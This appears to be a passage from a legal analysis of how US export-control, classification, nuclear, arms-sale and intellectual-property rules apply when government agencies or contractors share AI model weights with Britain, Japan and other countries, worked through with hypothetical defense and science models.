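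Two of the four purposes come from section 38(b)(2) of the Arms Export Control Act, which removes the license requirement for exports by or for an agency if they are for the agency's official use or for a foreign assistance or sales program. Only Congress could narrow these. The State Department added the other two, international agreements and Defense Department security cooperation, by regulation, so it could narrow them on its own. An Energy Department laboratory that relies on GOV depends on a Commerce Department regulation, which BIS can change quickly.

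### What an agency may send under Section 126.4

"Official use" means use by a US government agency. The Defense Department could send the defense model to an American headquarters in England for this purpose, but use by the UK Ministry of Defence would not count. The department might argue that strengthening an ally is part of its official business, but reading the term that broadly would make the regulation's other three purposes nearly unnecessary.

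An agency can also transfer a defense article to carry out a cooperative project under an international agreement or arrangement. The agreement must provide for the export, so a general promise to cooperate is not enough. It must also be either a binding international agreement or an arrangement authorized by a defense authorization act or by Title 10 (armed forces) or Title 22 (foreign relations) of the US Code. The State Department gives joint research, personnel exchanges and equipment loans as examples. The Defense Department can meet these conditions more easily than the Energy Department, most of whose legal powers are in Title 42.

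The main sales program is Foreign Military Sales, in which the US government itself sells arms to another government. The Defense Department could supply the defense model to Britain this way.

The fourth purpose, security cooperation, is available only to the Defense Department. It covers dealings with a foreign country's "security establishment" that build up an ally's capabilities, give US forces access to the country or strengthen relationships that serve US security interests. Giving the British ministry a planning model would easily qualify. The department would first have to get assurances about how the ministry would use the model and whether the ministry would pass it on.

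Until April 2019, Section 126.4 mainly covered temporary exports, a category that makes little sense for a file the recipient can copy. The State Department then extended the exemption to permanent exports and confirmed that it covers technical data, so it applies whether a model's weights count as software or information.

An agency cannot use Section 126.4(a) when it acts only as a "transmittal agent" for a private company. Suppose the company behind the defense model sold its own copy to the British ministry and asked the Pentagon to carry the drive to London because security rules required a government courier. The sale would still be private, so the company would need a license or another exemption.

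The exemption applies only to the ITAR's requirements. For example, if a model is on the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles, the agency must still do the case-by-case review that the regime's guidelines call for.

### "Subject to control by the President by other means"

Both Section 126.4 and GOV exempt certain programs that are "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". The executive branch uses licenses to decide whether an export is in the national interest. Some programs already have another way of making that decision, so a license would add little. In Foreign Military Sales, for example, the State Department decides whether a sale may go ahead, and the buyer must get US consent before passing the equipment to anyone else.

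The words "authorized by law" mean the agency needs legal authority for the program, so its officials cannot create an exemption just by agreeing to work with a foreign ministry.

BIS has applied the phrase to one agency by name, NASA. According to the eCFR text of GOV, BIS determined that a Space Act Agreement, the type of contract NASA uses with many of its partners, meets the test. The president does not personally approve each of these agreements, so the test seems to require that officials who answer to the president control the program, not that the White House review each transfer.

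By that standard, the Energy Department's work with Japan would probably qualify. The president launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and can tell the department to stop sharing at any time. The department would still have to identify its legal authority for the joint work, because an executive order cannot grant powers that Congress has not given. BIS's determination covers only NASA, but the Energy Department could ask for a similar one, which would give its laboratories more certainty than relying on an analogy to NASA.

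### When a contractor does the sending

Contractors run nearly all the national laboratories, so the person who uploads a model's weights will usually not be a federal employee. Federal staff at the National Energy Technology Laboratory could rely on the rules for agencies, but staff at Argonne or Oak Ridge would have to check the rules for contractors.

Section 126.4(a) treats a contractor's use of a defense article as the agency's official use if the contractor works in a government-controlled facility, a federal employee is responsible for preventing diversion, or DDTC has approved the arrangement at the agency's request. The State Department dropped a proposal to limit this rule to US persons. A Japanese citizen on the staff of an Energy Department laboratory could therefore use ITAR technical data there for contract work without a license. The rule would not cover a visiting researcher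 who worked only for the Japanese institute, because they would have no contract with the US government. The rule also does not allow releases of technical data to people from countries under a US arms embargo.

*Export Authorizations Pertaining to the U.S. Government* (Peters and Roberts 2023) explains that contractors exporting in support of government programs generally have to use Section 126.4(b). Under that paragraph, a contractor may send a defense article to a US agency at the agency's request, which can be oral. To send it to anyone else, such as a foreign government, the contractor needs written direction from an agency or must be acting under an international agreement or arrangement. The transfer must also serve a purpose for which the agency could have made it under Section 126.4(a).

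The State Department says that a contract can serve as the written direction and that each agency decides which of its officials may give such a direction. A company may need one even to send a defense article to its own office abroad. If the company wanted to prepare the defense model in its London office, for example, its contract could direct it to send the weights there. ArentFox Schiff's *The New 126.4 ITAR Exemption for Transfers by or for USG* warned that some contractors would act on a direction before finding out that the wrong official had given it.

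The Defense Technology Security Administration's *DoD Exemption Guidelines Summary* requires the direction to come from the defense office responsible for the activity. The Defense Department can then validate that the direction covers the company's transfer, but a company employee called the "empowered official" decides whether to claim the exemption. A company that relies on an international agreement instead does not need validation, although the guidelines strongly recommend checking with the responsible officials first.

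This leaves much of the risk with the company. If its empowered official misreads the direction, the company may have exported a defense article without a license, even though the Pentagon wanted the transfer.

### Countries under an arms embargo

Most ITAR exemptions do not apply to the countries listed in Section 126.1, which are under full or partial US arms embargoes. According to Peters and Roberts, Section 126.4 still allows an agency to export to them for its own official use or for an assistance or sales program, and a contractor to send items to a US agency. There is also a narrow exception for government space cooperation with Russia. Even then, Section 126.4(d) does not authorize an export that is inconsistent with a US or UN embargo or that a statute prohibits.

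A US embassy in an embargoed country could therefore keep the defense model on its own computers. If Congress had authorized military aid to the host government, a US agency might also be able to deliver the model to the host's army. A contractor could not make the same delivery at the agency's written direction, because that part of the exemption does not cover embargoed countries. ArentFox Schiff predicted in 2019 that some contractor would mistakenly rely on it when supplying equipment for Afghan forces.

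### License Exception GOV

GOV has several parts that could cover an AI system, and they differ in who can use them.

| Part of § 740.11 | Who can use it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(2)(ii) | A US agency, and contractor staff in a government facility or under a federal employee's direct supervision | The agency's official use, or a program with foreign governments that is authorized by law and under presidential control |
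| (b)(2)(iii)(B) | A contractor supporting such a program | Four conditions, including written authorization |
| (b)(2)(iv) | Anyone acting on a written request or directive from the Defense or Energy Department | No others in the paragraph itself |
| (b)(2)(vi) | A government contractor | The contract provides for the technology, which is not for developing or producing certain military items |
| (c) | Any exporter | The recipient is an agency of a "cooperating government", and the item is not on a list of exclusions |

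Paragraph (b)(2)(ii) suits the national laboratories well because it covers people who provide "scientific or technical support" under contract, such as employees of federally funded research facilities. Argonne's scientists qualify while they work at the laboratory, because the government owns it. A scientist who uploaded the weights from home might not qualify without direct supervision by a federal employee, and neither would a company's engineers working from their own offices. Because the paragraph refers to individuals, it is less clear that the company operating the laboratory could use this part of GOV in its own name. As under the ITAR, an agency cannot use it when acting as a transmittal agent for someone else.

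Part (b)(2)(iii)(B) is meant for contractors and requires more paperwork:

1. The agreement with the foreign government must be in force, or the arrangement must be in operation.
2. The head of the responsible US agency, or someone that person designates, must authorize the exporter in writing to use GOV. The authorization must specify the items, the recipients and any restrictions.
3. The exporter must have a contract with a US agency to provide the items under the agreement or arrangement.
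4. The items must not be under control for reasons related to chemical or biological weapons.

Unlike the ITAR exemption, this part of GOV does not require the arrangement to be binding or to be based on particular titles of the US Code. The statement of intent with Japan might therefore be enough once the joint program is running. The fourth condition could matter for the biotechnology part of the partnership, because a laboratory could not use this part of GOV for a biology model whose weights fell under an entry for technology to produce dangerous pathogens.

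The broadest part is (b)(2)(iv), which covers exports made "pursuant to an official written request or directive" from the Defense or Energy Department. Peters and Roberts described it in 2023 as covering only Defense Department directives, but the text in force in June 2026 also includes the Energy Department. The paragraph does not require an agreement with the recipient's government or specify which official must sign. An Energy Department laboratory with a controlled model may therefore need only a letter from the department. The letter should still describe the model, the recipient and the purpose, because it would be hard to show later that a vague directive covered the transfer.

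Part (b)(2)(vi) could help a company that builds a model for the government, but it covers only technology. A company that used it to send weights would rely on the view that weights are technology rather than software, which is plausible but not settled. It is also unclear whether a contract that mentions sharing "research results" provides for sending a particular model.

Another part of GOV allows "temporary" exports for foreign assistance and sales programs. The exporter must get the item back within four years or obtain another authorization. That works for a loaned server but not for model weights, because the recipient could return the drive and keep a copy.

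### Exports to cooperating governments

Under GOV's paragraph (c), any exporter may send an eligible item to an agency of a cooperating government for official use in that government's territory. No US agency has to take part in the transfer. The cooperating governments are Singapore, Taiwan and those in Country Group A:1, which includes Japan and the United Kingdom.

The recipient must be a governmental agency, such as a Japanese ministry, so a private university would not qualify. Many of Japan's national research institutes are harder to classify because they are separate legal bodies supervised by a ministry. The definition includes "other governmental agencies", which probably covers them, but the laboratory should ask the institute about its legal status and keep a record of the answer.

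Paragraph (c) also excludes many sensitive items, including certain encryption items, cybersecurity items, anything under nuclear nonproliferation controls and everything on BIS's Very Sensitive List. Items on the less restrictive Sensitive List are eligible only if they are going to NATO or to close partners such as Japan and the United Kingdom. If a laboratory trained a model specifically to write intrusion software, it could not use paragraph (c) to send that model to the Japanese government, though it might still be able to send it under a written directive from the Energy Department.

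### Chips, letters and the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts which license exceptions exporters can use to send advanced chips to certain countries. Under both a late 2024 version of the rules on the BIS website and the eCFR text from July 2026, exporters could still use paragraph (b) of license exception GOV, which covers US government transfers, but not paragraph (c). Sending servers with advanced chips to a partner such as Brazil, which is not a cooperating government, now requires a license. If the Energy Department directed the laboratory in writing to send a Brazilian institute the science model on such servers, paragraph (b) could remove the need for a license.

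The November 2026 chip rule amended the part of the EAR that contains GOV and removed several other license exceptions. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's account mentions a change to GOV, so the June 2026 wording is probably still in force. An exporter should check the current text before relying on it.

An is-informed letter can require a license even where GOV would otherwise apply. If BIS sent the laboratory a letter under Section 744.22, the military-intelligence rule, the laboratory could not rely on Japan's status as a cooperating government. Paragraph (b)(2)(ii) of GOV would still be available, so scientists working on site for a qualifying government program could probably send the science model to Japan.

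A letter under § 4817, the emerging-technology power, might make even (b)(2)(ii) unavailable. BIS does not appear to have published a decision on whether GOV still applies when a letter covers an AI model. A contractor that receives such a letter should get a written answer from BIS before sending anything, even if it thinks (b)(2)(ii) applies.

### The AUKUS exemption

Transfers to the United Kingdom and Australia have an extra exemption, named after AUKUS, the two countries' security partnership with the United States. The State Department adopted it in August 2024 as § 126.7 of the ITAR. The eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom* permits license-free transfers of defense articles and services among US, UK and Australian national government agencies, eligible US companies registered with DDTC, and approved British and Australian organizations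 called "Authorized Users".

The AUKUS exemption does not require a government program or written direction, so a company can use it for an ordinary commercial sale. But several other conditions apply:

- The transfer must be to or within the three countries.
- Its value must not exceed the amounts above which the State Department has to notify Congress.
- It must not involve manufacturing significant military equipment abroad.
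- The item must not be on the list of excluded technologies in Supplement No. 2 to part 126.

The excluded technologies include certain missile systems and equipment for designing and testing nuclear weapons. A general planning model is less likely to be excluded than a model that simulates one of those weapons in detail. The company should check each component of the defense model, including any technical data it sends with the weights.

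Some of the conditions are hard to apply to AI. A copy of a model may be hard to value, because the model cost a lot to train but costs almost nothing to duplicate. The manufacturing condition matters because a classified model counts as significant military equipment. Running a copy of the model in Britain is not manufacturing in any ordinary sense. An agreement for a British company to produce new versions might not meet the condition, though it seems to have been written for physical equipment.

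The exemption covers both the weights and the training of British staff. It would not cover a first delivery to British forces in Estonia, because Estonia is outside the three countries. Japan is not part of the arrangement, so the company would need a different exemption or a license to send the same model to the Japanese defense ministry.

### Applying the exemptions to the defense model

The defense model is on the Munitions List, so License Exception GOV does not apply, and the company and the Pentagon would need an ITAR exemption to share it without a license. Peters and Roberts note that Section 126.4 can generally cover classified transfers. Separate rules on protecting classified information still apply, including to transfers under the AUKUS exemption.

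| Exemption | Does it cover the transfer to the UK Ministry of Defence? |
|---|---|
| § 126.4(a)(1), official use | No, because the British ministry will be using the model |
| § 126.4(a)(2), agreement or arrangement | Yes, if a qualifying agreement provides for the transfer |
| § 126.4(a)(3), assistance or sales | Yes, if the Pentagon supplies the model through such a program |
| § 126.4(a)(4), security cooperation | Yes, if the Pentagon has legal authority for the activity and gets the required assurances |
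| § 126.4(b)(2), transfer by a contractor | Yes, if one of the three purposes above applies and the company has written direction or acts under the agreement |
| § 126.7, AUKUS | Yes, if the company is registered and the model meets the other conditions |

The simplest arrangement would be for the Pentagon to treat the transfer as security cooperation and direct the company in writing to carry it out. The direction should cover the weights, the installation and the training of British staff.

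Suppose a Pentagon official at a meeting in London tells the company's engineers to install the model, and they do so the next day with nothing in writing. An oral request is enough only when a contractor is sending something to a US agency, so Section 126.4(b)(2) does not cover the installation unless an international agreement or arrangement covers it. A letter signed a week later probably would not help, because the transfer would already have taken place without written direction.

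The AUKUS exemption might still protect the company if it met all the conditions when it sent the weights. The exemption would not cover sending them to the Japanese defense ministry, so without an agreement the company would have exported the model illegally. A Pentagon employee, however, could have sent the ministry the same file under Section 126.4(a) without any written direction.

### Applying the exemptions to the science model

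The science model as described is EAR99 and needs no exemption for Japan. An exemption could matter if the laboratory added a module for designing carbon composites and that module needed a license.

Paragraph (c) is probably the easiest option. Japan is a cooperating government, so the institute can receive the module for official use if it is a governmental agency. The exclusions are unlikely to cover composite-design software for Japan. If the institute's legal status is unclear, the laboratory can ask the Energy Department for a written directive under (b)(2)(iv). The laboratory's on-site scientists may also qualify under (b)(2)(ii), because they would be carrying out a US government program with Japan. Paragraph (b)(2)(iii)(B) is the least convenient, since the laboratory's general operating contract might not count as a contract to provide this module to Japan.

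A tool for predicting radar cross sections would be harder to share. It could be on the Munitions List, and License Exception GOV does not cover items there. The laboratory's contractor could get written direction from the Energy Department, but the transfer would also have to serve one of the purposes in Section 126.4(a). The Japanese institute's research is not official use by the department, and only the Defense Department can rely on security cooperation. The Genesis partnership does not look like a foreign assistance or sales program. The remaining option is an international agreement, but a statement of intent is probably not binding. Unless another agreement with Japan provided for the export, the laboratory would need approval from DDTC. An unclassified research tool for Japan could therefore need a license even though a classified planning model for Britain does not.

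China is under a US arms embargo. If the recipient were a government institute there, the laboratory could generally still send the EAR99 version without a license, but it would need a license or an exception to send the composites module. Paragraph (c) would not apply, because China is not a cooperating government. Paragraph (b)(2)(ii) would require a legally authorized program with the Chinese government.

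However, paragraph (b)(2)(iv) does not exclude China, so a written directive from the Energy Department could satisfy it. Limits elsewhere in the EAR might still prevent the transfer. The main practical obstacle would probably be finding an official willing to sign the directive.

Sending even the EAR99 version to an institute in Iran would require authorization. GOV also prohibits sending most items on the Commerce Control List to Iran's military, police or intelligence services.

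The radar tool could not realistically go to either country. The part of Section 126.4 that lets contractors act on written direction does not apply to embargoed destinations, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for exports to those destinations. The laboratory would have to remove the tool before sharing the rest of the model with China.

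## Other laws that bind a government transfer

Neither Section 126.4 nor License Exception GOV overrides other laws. GOV's main agency provision, in the eCFR, still bars an agency from making an export that a statute or another rule prohibits. The president can set aside some of these laws, but not all.

| Subject | Who decides | Can the president override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classified military information | The department or agency that originated it | Yes |
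| National intelligence | The Director of National Intelligence | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons data | The Energy and Defense Departments, under an agreement that Congress has reviewed | Not by any waiver in the statute |
| Civil nuclear technology | The Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement | No general waiver |
| Large arms sales | The State Department, after notice to Congress | Yes, by declaring an emergency |
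| Arms embargoes | Mainly the State Department | Often, on conditions set by statute |
| Company-owned code, data or weights | The owner, unless a contract already allows the transfer | No, but the government can buy the rights |

### Classified military information

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows an authorized official to classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Government control is enough, so an official can classify the defense model even if the company still owns it. Because this is a presidential order, the president can amend it or approve a disclosure that it would otherwise forbid.

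The National Disclosure Policy determines which classified military information foreign governments may receive. Only disclosure officials get the full policy, but the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), the directive that applies it within the Pentagon, lists five tests:

1. The disclosure is consistent with US foreign policy and security objectives toward the recipient.
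2. It is consistent with US military security, including the risk if advanced technology leaks.
3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
4. The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The disclosure includes only what its purpose requires.

Britain should pass the first and third tests easily. The second is harder, because officials must consider the damage from a leak whoever the recipient is, and nobody can recall leaked weights. The fifth is also hard to apply to AI. When the Pentagon sells equipment, it may disclose how to operate and maintain the equipment but must withhold research data and production know-how. A weights file is both the finished product and the main result of the research, and British engineers could train it further. The Pentagon could meet this test more easily by installing the model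 on a locked system that lets British staff use it but not copy the weights.

The training data could cause more trouble than any of the five tests. Only an official from the part of the Defense Department that originated the information can approve its release. If several departments control the information, all of them must agree, and information from a foreign government requires that government's express written consent. The defense model, for example, might have been trained on Army plans, Navy exercises and reports supplied by France.

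The directive predates language models, so it does not address whether a model's weights contain its training documents, and the ITAR do not settle the question either. If officials assumed that weights do contain them, the company could need consent from every originator, including the French government. If an originator refused, the company might have to retrain the model without that originator's material.

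Approval comes with further conditions. Before the disclosure, the British government must confirm that its users have security clearances. The weights must travel through official channels or another route that both governments have agreed on, so the company cannot upload them to a British server on its own. An existing security agreement between the two countries can satisfy most of the standing conditions. British staff can start training on the classified system only after their government has agreed to acquire it or the Pentagon has issued a formal training order.

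Officials must also get authorization before making any proposal that could lead to a disclosure. A Pentagon official who offered the defense model to British counterparts without authorization would break the policy even if no file left the United States.

The Secretary of Defense, the deputy secretary and an interagency committee can grant exceptions. In actual or imminent hostilities, a senior US commander may also disclose information classified up to Top Secret to an ally taking part in the fighting, if combined operations require it.

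These tests may change. A December 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to produce a framework for reforming disclosure policy. The framework must include recommendations for updating the National Disclosure Policy to accommodate AI. The Pentagon has a year after submitting the framework to revise the policy.

### Intelligence

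The military disclosure process does not cover national intelligence, which includes assessments that several agencies produce together. The 1992 directive assigns decisions about disclosing national intelligence to the Director of Central Intelligence, a role that has since passed to the Director of National Intelligence. The director also has a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources and methods.

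If the company trained the defense model on such assessments, the Pentagon could not approve the transfer alone. The intelligence agencies would probably worry less about exposing the assessments themselves than about users learning how the agencies collected the information, which a long series of questions might reveal. Permission to share a finished report with Britain does not automatically cover a model trained on thousands of such reports, even though the two countries already share a great deal of intelligence.

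### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act protects "Restricted Data," which it defines as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category under the act.

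Restricted Data is often called "born secret" because, unlike ordinary classified information, it is classified without an official deciding to classify it. A model at one of the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) could raise this issue by learning Restricted Data from classified test results and simulation codes, or by combining unclassified facts into a weapon design that nobody had given it. A laboratory that kept classified files out of the training data would therefore still need to test what the model could work out.

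The Energy Department needs an agreement for cooperation that covers the exchange before it can share Restricted Data with a foreign government. Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act imposes this requirement, and a directive under License Exception GOV does not satisfy it. Section 123 sets out how the government makes such an agreement. Military agreements must go to Congress for 60 days of continuous session before they take effect. Weapon design information can go only to a country that has made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, and only if further conditions are met.

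Britain qualifies, and the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement provides for such exchanges. Japan has no nuclear weapons, so it could not receive a model containing weapon design data under this provision. A president might claim constitutional authority to share the data anyway, but the act contains no waiver for this purpose, and courts have not settled how far that authority goes.

If the defense planning model was trained on nuclear scenarios, it might contain data about the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers or yields. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly remove such data from the Restricted Data category. The government then protects it much like other defense secrets, but sharing it abroad still requires an agreement under the Atomic Energy Act.

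A separate Department of Defense instruction, *DoDI 5030.14* (2011), governs the disclosure of atomic information. According to the scope note in GlobalSpec's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Foreign Governments and Regional Defense Organizations*, the joint Energy Department and Navy propulsion program instead handles disclosures to Britain about US naval reactors.

### Civil nuclear technology

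10 CFR part 810, an Energy Department regulation, governs unclassified nuclear technology. It covers direct or indirect American help with producing special nuclear material abroad, so it applies to most civilian reactor technology. Its definition of technical data includes algorithms and computer codes that can affect that production. A model trained to design reactor fuel could easily qualify, but a general materials model probably would not.

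Part 810 excludes public information, the results of fundamental research and most fusion technology. The fusion exclusion helps the partnership with Japan, which includes fusion. Most assistance to civilian reactor projects in Japan or the United Kingdom has a general authorization, so the exporter reports the activity but does not apply for permission. Technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel requires specific authorization for every country. To grant it, the Secretary of Energy must find that the activity would not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", obtain the State Department's concurrence, and consult the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

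The regulation's definition of a "person" excludes the Energy Department but includes private companies. Federal employees could therefore share a reactor model without a part 810 authorization, while the contractor that runs the laboratory would have to check whether it needed one. A contractor acting on the department's instructions might argue that the activity is the department's own, but it should get the department's written agreement before relying on that argument.

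### Foreign Military Sales and notice to Congress

If the Pentagon supplied the defense model to Britain through Foreign Military Sales, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency would carry out the sale. The ITAR do not apply to these sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), but Congress must receive advance notice of the larger ones.

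The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) gives these thresholds, which also apply when a company sells directly under a State Department license:

| Buyer | Major defense equipment | Other defense articles and services | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand | $25 million | $100 million | 15 days |
| Other countries | $14 million | $50 million | 30 days |

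*Amendments to Arms Export Control Act* (Zinke, 2026) proposed in June to raise the thresholds for major defense equipment to $55 million and $30 million. A copy of the statute checked on November 11 still had the lower figures.

The defense model could count as major defense equipment, which the Arms Export Control Act defines as significant military equipment with one-time research and development costs above $50 million or total production costs above $200 million. The defense model is significant military equipment because it is classified, so it would meet the definition if it cost more than $50 million to develop.

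Under the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*, whether Congress gets notice then depends on the price at which the government offers to sell the item. The same section's paragraph on reporting transfers to third countries instead uses the original acquisition cost. This difference suggests that the cost of developing an AI model does not by itself trigger notice of a sale.

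However, development costs can affect the price and therefore whether Congress reviews the sale. The act generally requires the Pentagon to charge buyers a share of the one-time costs of major defense equipment, although the Pentagon can reduce or waive the charge for NATO members and Japan. Suppose the defense model cost $600 million to develop, and Britain also needs $20 million of ordinary servers and training. If the Pentagon waives the charge and provides the weights for almost nothing, the sale is worth about $20 million and requires no advance notice to Congress. If it charges 5 percent of the development cost, the model alone costs $30 million and the sale requires notice.

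The State Department normally notifies the foreign affairs committees informally 20 to 40 days before it sends formal notice, so a sale to Britain could take 35 to 55 days in total to clear Congress. The department generally will not send formal notice while a member has a "hold" on the sale, although it legally can. Congress has never blocked a sale through a joint resolution of disapproval. It passed three in 2019, but President Trump vetoed them.

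The president can skip the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires the sale. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used this power in March 2026 for sales to Israel and the United Arab Emirates. An emergency certification would be hard to justify for a planning model that Britain did not urgently need, but the statute leaves that judgment to the president.

Frequent updates could delay a transfer more than the original notice does. If a system's capabilities improve after the government notifies Congress of a sale but before delivery, the government must send Congress a report at least 45 days before delivering the improved version. This requirement lasts ten years after the notice. If the company retrains the model every month, the version ready for delivery might be better than the one Congress reviewed. To avoid this delay, the Pentagon could freeze the version to be delivered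 or describe the expected improvements in the original notice.

Joint projects with NATO countries are exempt from parts of this review. A free transfer under a security cooperation program involves no letter of offer, so the notice rules for sales do not apply. But the Pentagon needs another statute that authorizes the gift, and it may have to notify Congress under that statute. The U.S. Code's *Reports to Congress* requires a separate certification before certain leases and loans.

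Congress has also tried to speed up sales to close allies. Section 10422 of the U.S. Code requires the president to submit, every two years, a list of technologies that the government has cleared in advance for sale to Australia, Britain and Canada. If AI planning systems were on that list, the Pentagon could settle some of the policy questions before Britain asked for such a system.

### International agreements and embargoes

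Under 1 U.S.C. 112b, the State Department must send Congress the text of international agreements after officials conclude them. The law also covers nonbinding documents that could significantly affect US foreign policy. According to the Department of Energy, the partnership with Japan builds on a statement of intent from January 2026, and Gonokami described another statement signed in June. A billion-dollar partnership probably must be reported, but reporting it does not stop the work.

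A binding agreement could cause more delay, because an agency must consult the Secretary of State before concluding one. The laboratory could face this delay if it needs an agreement with Japan to use Section 126.4 for a tool on the Munitions List. For Britain, the U.S. Code's *Reporting related to the AUKUS partnership* requires the president to send Congress any nonbinding document related to AUKUS within 30 days.

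Arms embargoes do not affect either example, but they could affect later partners. Some are executive policy, which the president can change, and others are set by statute. Section 40 of the Arms Export Control Act, for example, prohibits the US government itself from providing munitions to governments that it has designated as supporters of terrorism. The president can waive that prohibition for a particular transaction, but must find that the transaction is essential to national security and report to Congress at least 15 days before it takes place.

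### Rights that companies keep

A government-built system can contain a company's model, code or data. The Genesis Mission order, published in the Federal Register, requires the Energy Secretary to set policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from AI-directed experiments. The order does not transfer anyone's existing rights to the government.

The government's rights in the defense model depend largely on who paid for each part. Under the Defense Department's standard contract terms, the government normally gets unlimited rights in software it fully funded. If the company and the government shared the cost, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which allow transfers to foreign governments but not commercial use. If the company paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the government normally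 gets the same license as other customers.

Suppose the Pentagon paid a company to train its existing commercial model further on military data. The government might be free to share the military data and additional code but not the commercial model. The finished weights combine the two, and separating them may be impossible. Standard contract terms also distinguish software from technical data, and weights don't fit neatly into either category. The contract should therefore mention weights explicitly and specify which foreign governments may receive them.

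An agency cannot avoid this problem by classifying the model. The Pentagon's disclosure directive prohibits releasing company-owned information, classified or not, unless the owner consents or legislation authorizes the release. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

The science model has fewer owners if the laboratory built it from scratch. The government normally gets broad rights in data and software that a laboratory contractor first produces under its operating contract. But the contractor can sometimes get permission to claim copyright in software, and the government is then left with a license for use "by or on behalf of the Government". That license may not cover a copy for the Japanese institute's own research.

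Cooperative research agreements with companies can also restrict a transfer, because they can keep some results confidential for up to five years. If the laboratory trained the model on those results, it would need to check whether the weights could reveal them. Before training begins, it should also agree with its Japanese partners on who will own jointly trained models.

An owner who objects may have few ways to stop a federal agency. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the usual remedy for government infringement of a patent or copyright is to sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. The statute does not cover claims that arise abroad, so the owner might have to sue the Japanese institute in Japan. An institute that wanted to use the model for years would probably insist on a clear license before accepting it.

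### The approvals most likely to cause delay

| Requirement | The defense model for Britain | The science model for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign disclosure approval | Required | Not required while the model is unclassified |
| Atomic Energy Act agreement | Required if the model contains nuclear weapons data | Not required for ordinary materials data |
| Part 810 | Unlikely to apply | Possible if the model covers reactor materials |
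| Notice of a sale to Congress | Depends on the price and the legal route | Not required |
| Company consent | Likely if the company used its own commercial model | Possible if the laboratory used outside code, weights or data |

Foreign disclosure approval is the requirement most likely to stop or delay the defense model. The Pentagon can probably find an export exemption within its own powers, but it cannot consent on behalf of an intelligence agency or the French government. It should ask the company to record the origin of every classified training document and seek consent before training starts. If the approvals are in place by then, notifying Congress may become the main source of delay.

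For the science model, the most likely obstacle is getting consent from a company whose model, code or data the laboratory used. If the government owns everything in the model, these other laws should cause little delay. But if a weapons laboratory trained the same model on nuclear weapon designs, the Atomic Energy Act would prohibit the transfer to Japan, even with a written directive from the Energy Department.

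## Whether publishing the weights takes them outside the rules

The Energy Department could put the science model's weights online for anyone to download, as it chose to do with Genesis-Science-1, instead of sending them to one Japanese institute. The EAR do not cover unclassified weights that are available to everyone, so no one would need a license to send or receive them. The ITAR also exclude public information, but a file posted online generally qualifies only with government approval.

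### What counts as published under the EAR

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The section covers both technology and software, so the test is the same whichever category weights fall into.

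The weights would not count as published if the laboratory gave them only to approved institutions or prohibited users from passing on copies. The effect of a ban on using them for weapons research is less clear, but the weights would probably still qualify as published because the ban limits what people do with the model, not who may have it. A standard open-source license would avoid this uncertainty because it contains no such ban.

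Giving the Japanese institute a copy does not publish the weights, however many people there use it, because the public cannot get it. Hosted access does not publish the weights either. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked § 734.7 against the June 2026 order, but this seems doubtful because customers could use the company's models but not download them.

There are two exceptions for published files:

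- **Encryption software under 5D002** generally stays under the EAR unless its source code is also public and meets separate conditions. The laboratory should check any such software that it releases with the weights.
- **Files for making certain firearms** stay under the EAR if they are on the internet and ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Weights are not such a file, even if the model could help someone write one. A training dataset that contained such files would be a problem if the laboratory published it too.

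Being on the Commerce Control List does not by itself disqualify an item from the exclusion for published material. Suppose the science model includes the module for designing carbon composites. The laboratory might need a license or a license exception to send the module privately to Japan, but the EAR would let it post the same module publicly without either. This seems backwards as a security policy. The Harvard Law Review attributes the exclusion to First Amendment values of free access to information.

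Publishing does not seem to need a license either. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older official Q&A, explained that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". On that reading, Anthropic could have escaped the June order by posting both models' weights online. Commerce would presumably have replied that an upload exports something that is not yet public, and the current wording ("has been made available") leaves room for that argument. No company appears to have tested it.

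The laboratory may also be able to share the weights with Japanese colleagues shortly before publication. Section 734.7 covers sending datasets, algorithms or any other "representation of knowledge" to co-authors, reviewers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the sender intends to make them public once a journal or conference accepts them. The laboratory should finish its security review before sharing the weights this way, because a neighboring exclusion for fundamental research, § 734.8 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), generally does not apply while the government can still restrict publication, and BIS might take a similar view of weights awaiting clearance.

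### The narrower rule for military information

The ITAR's equivalent is the "public domain", which *§ 120.34* of the Code of Federal Regulations defines mainly by listing channels such as newsstands, libraries, patents and second-class mail. The list does not mention websites, and the entry that best fits a downloadable model is public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency".

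"Cognizant" roughly means responsible, but the definition does not specify how to identify the responsible agency. The Energy Department has a good claim to be that agency if it paid for a tool that predicts radar cross sections. The Defense Department might disagree, because the tool could help an adversary detect American aircraft. A careful laboratory would get written approval from both departments.

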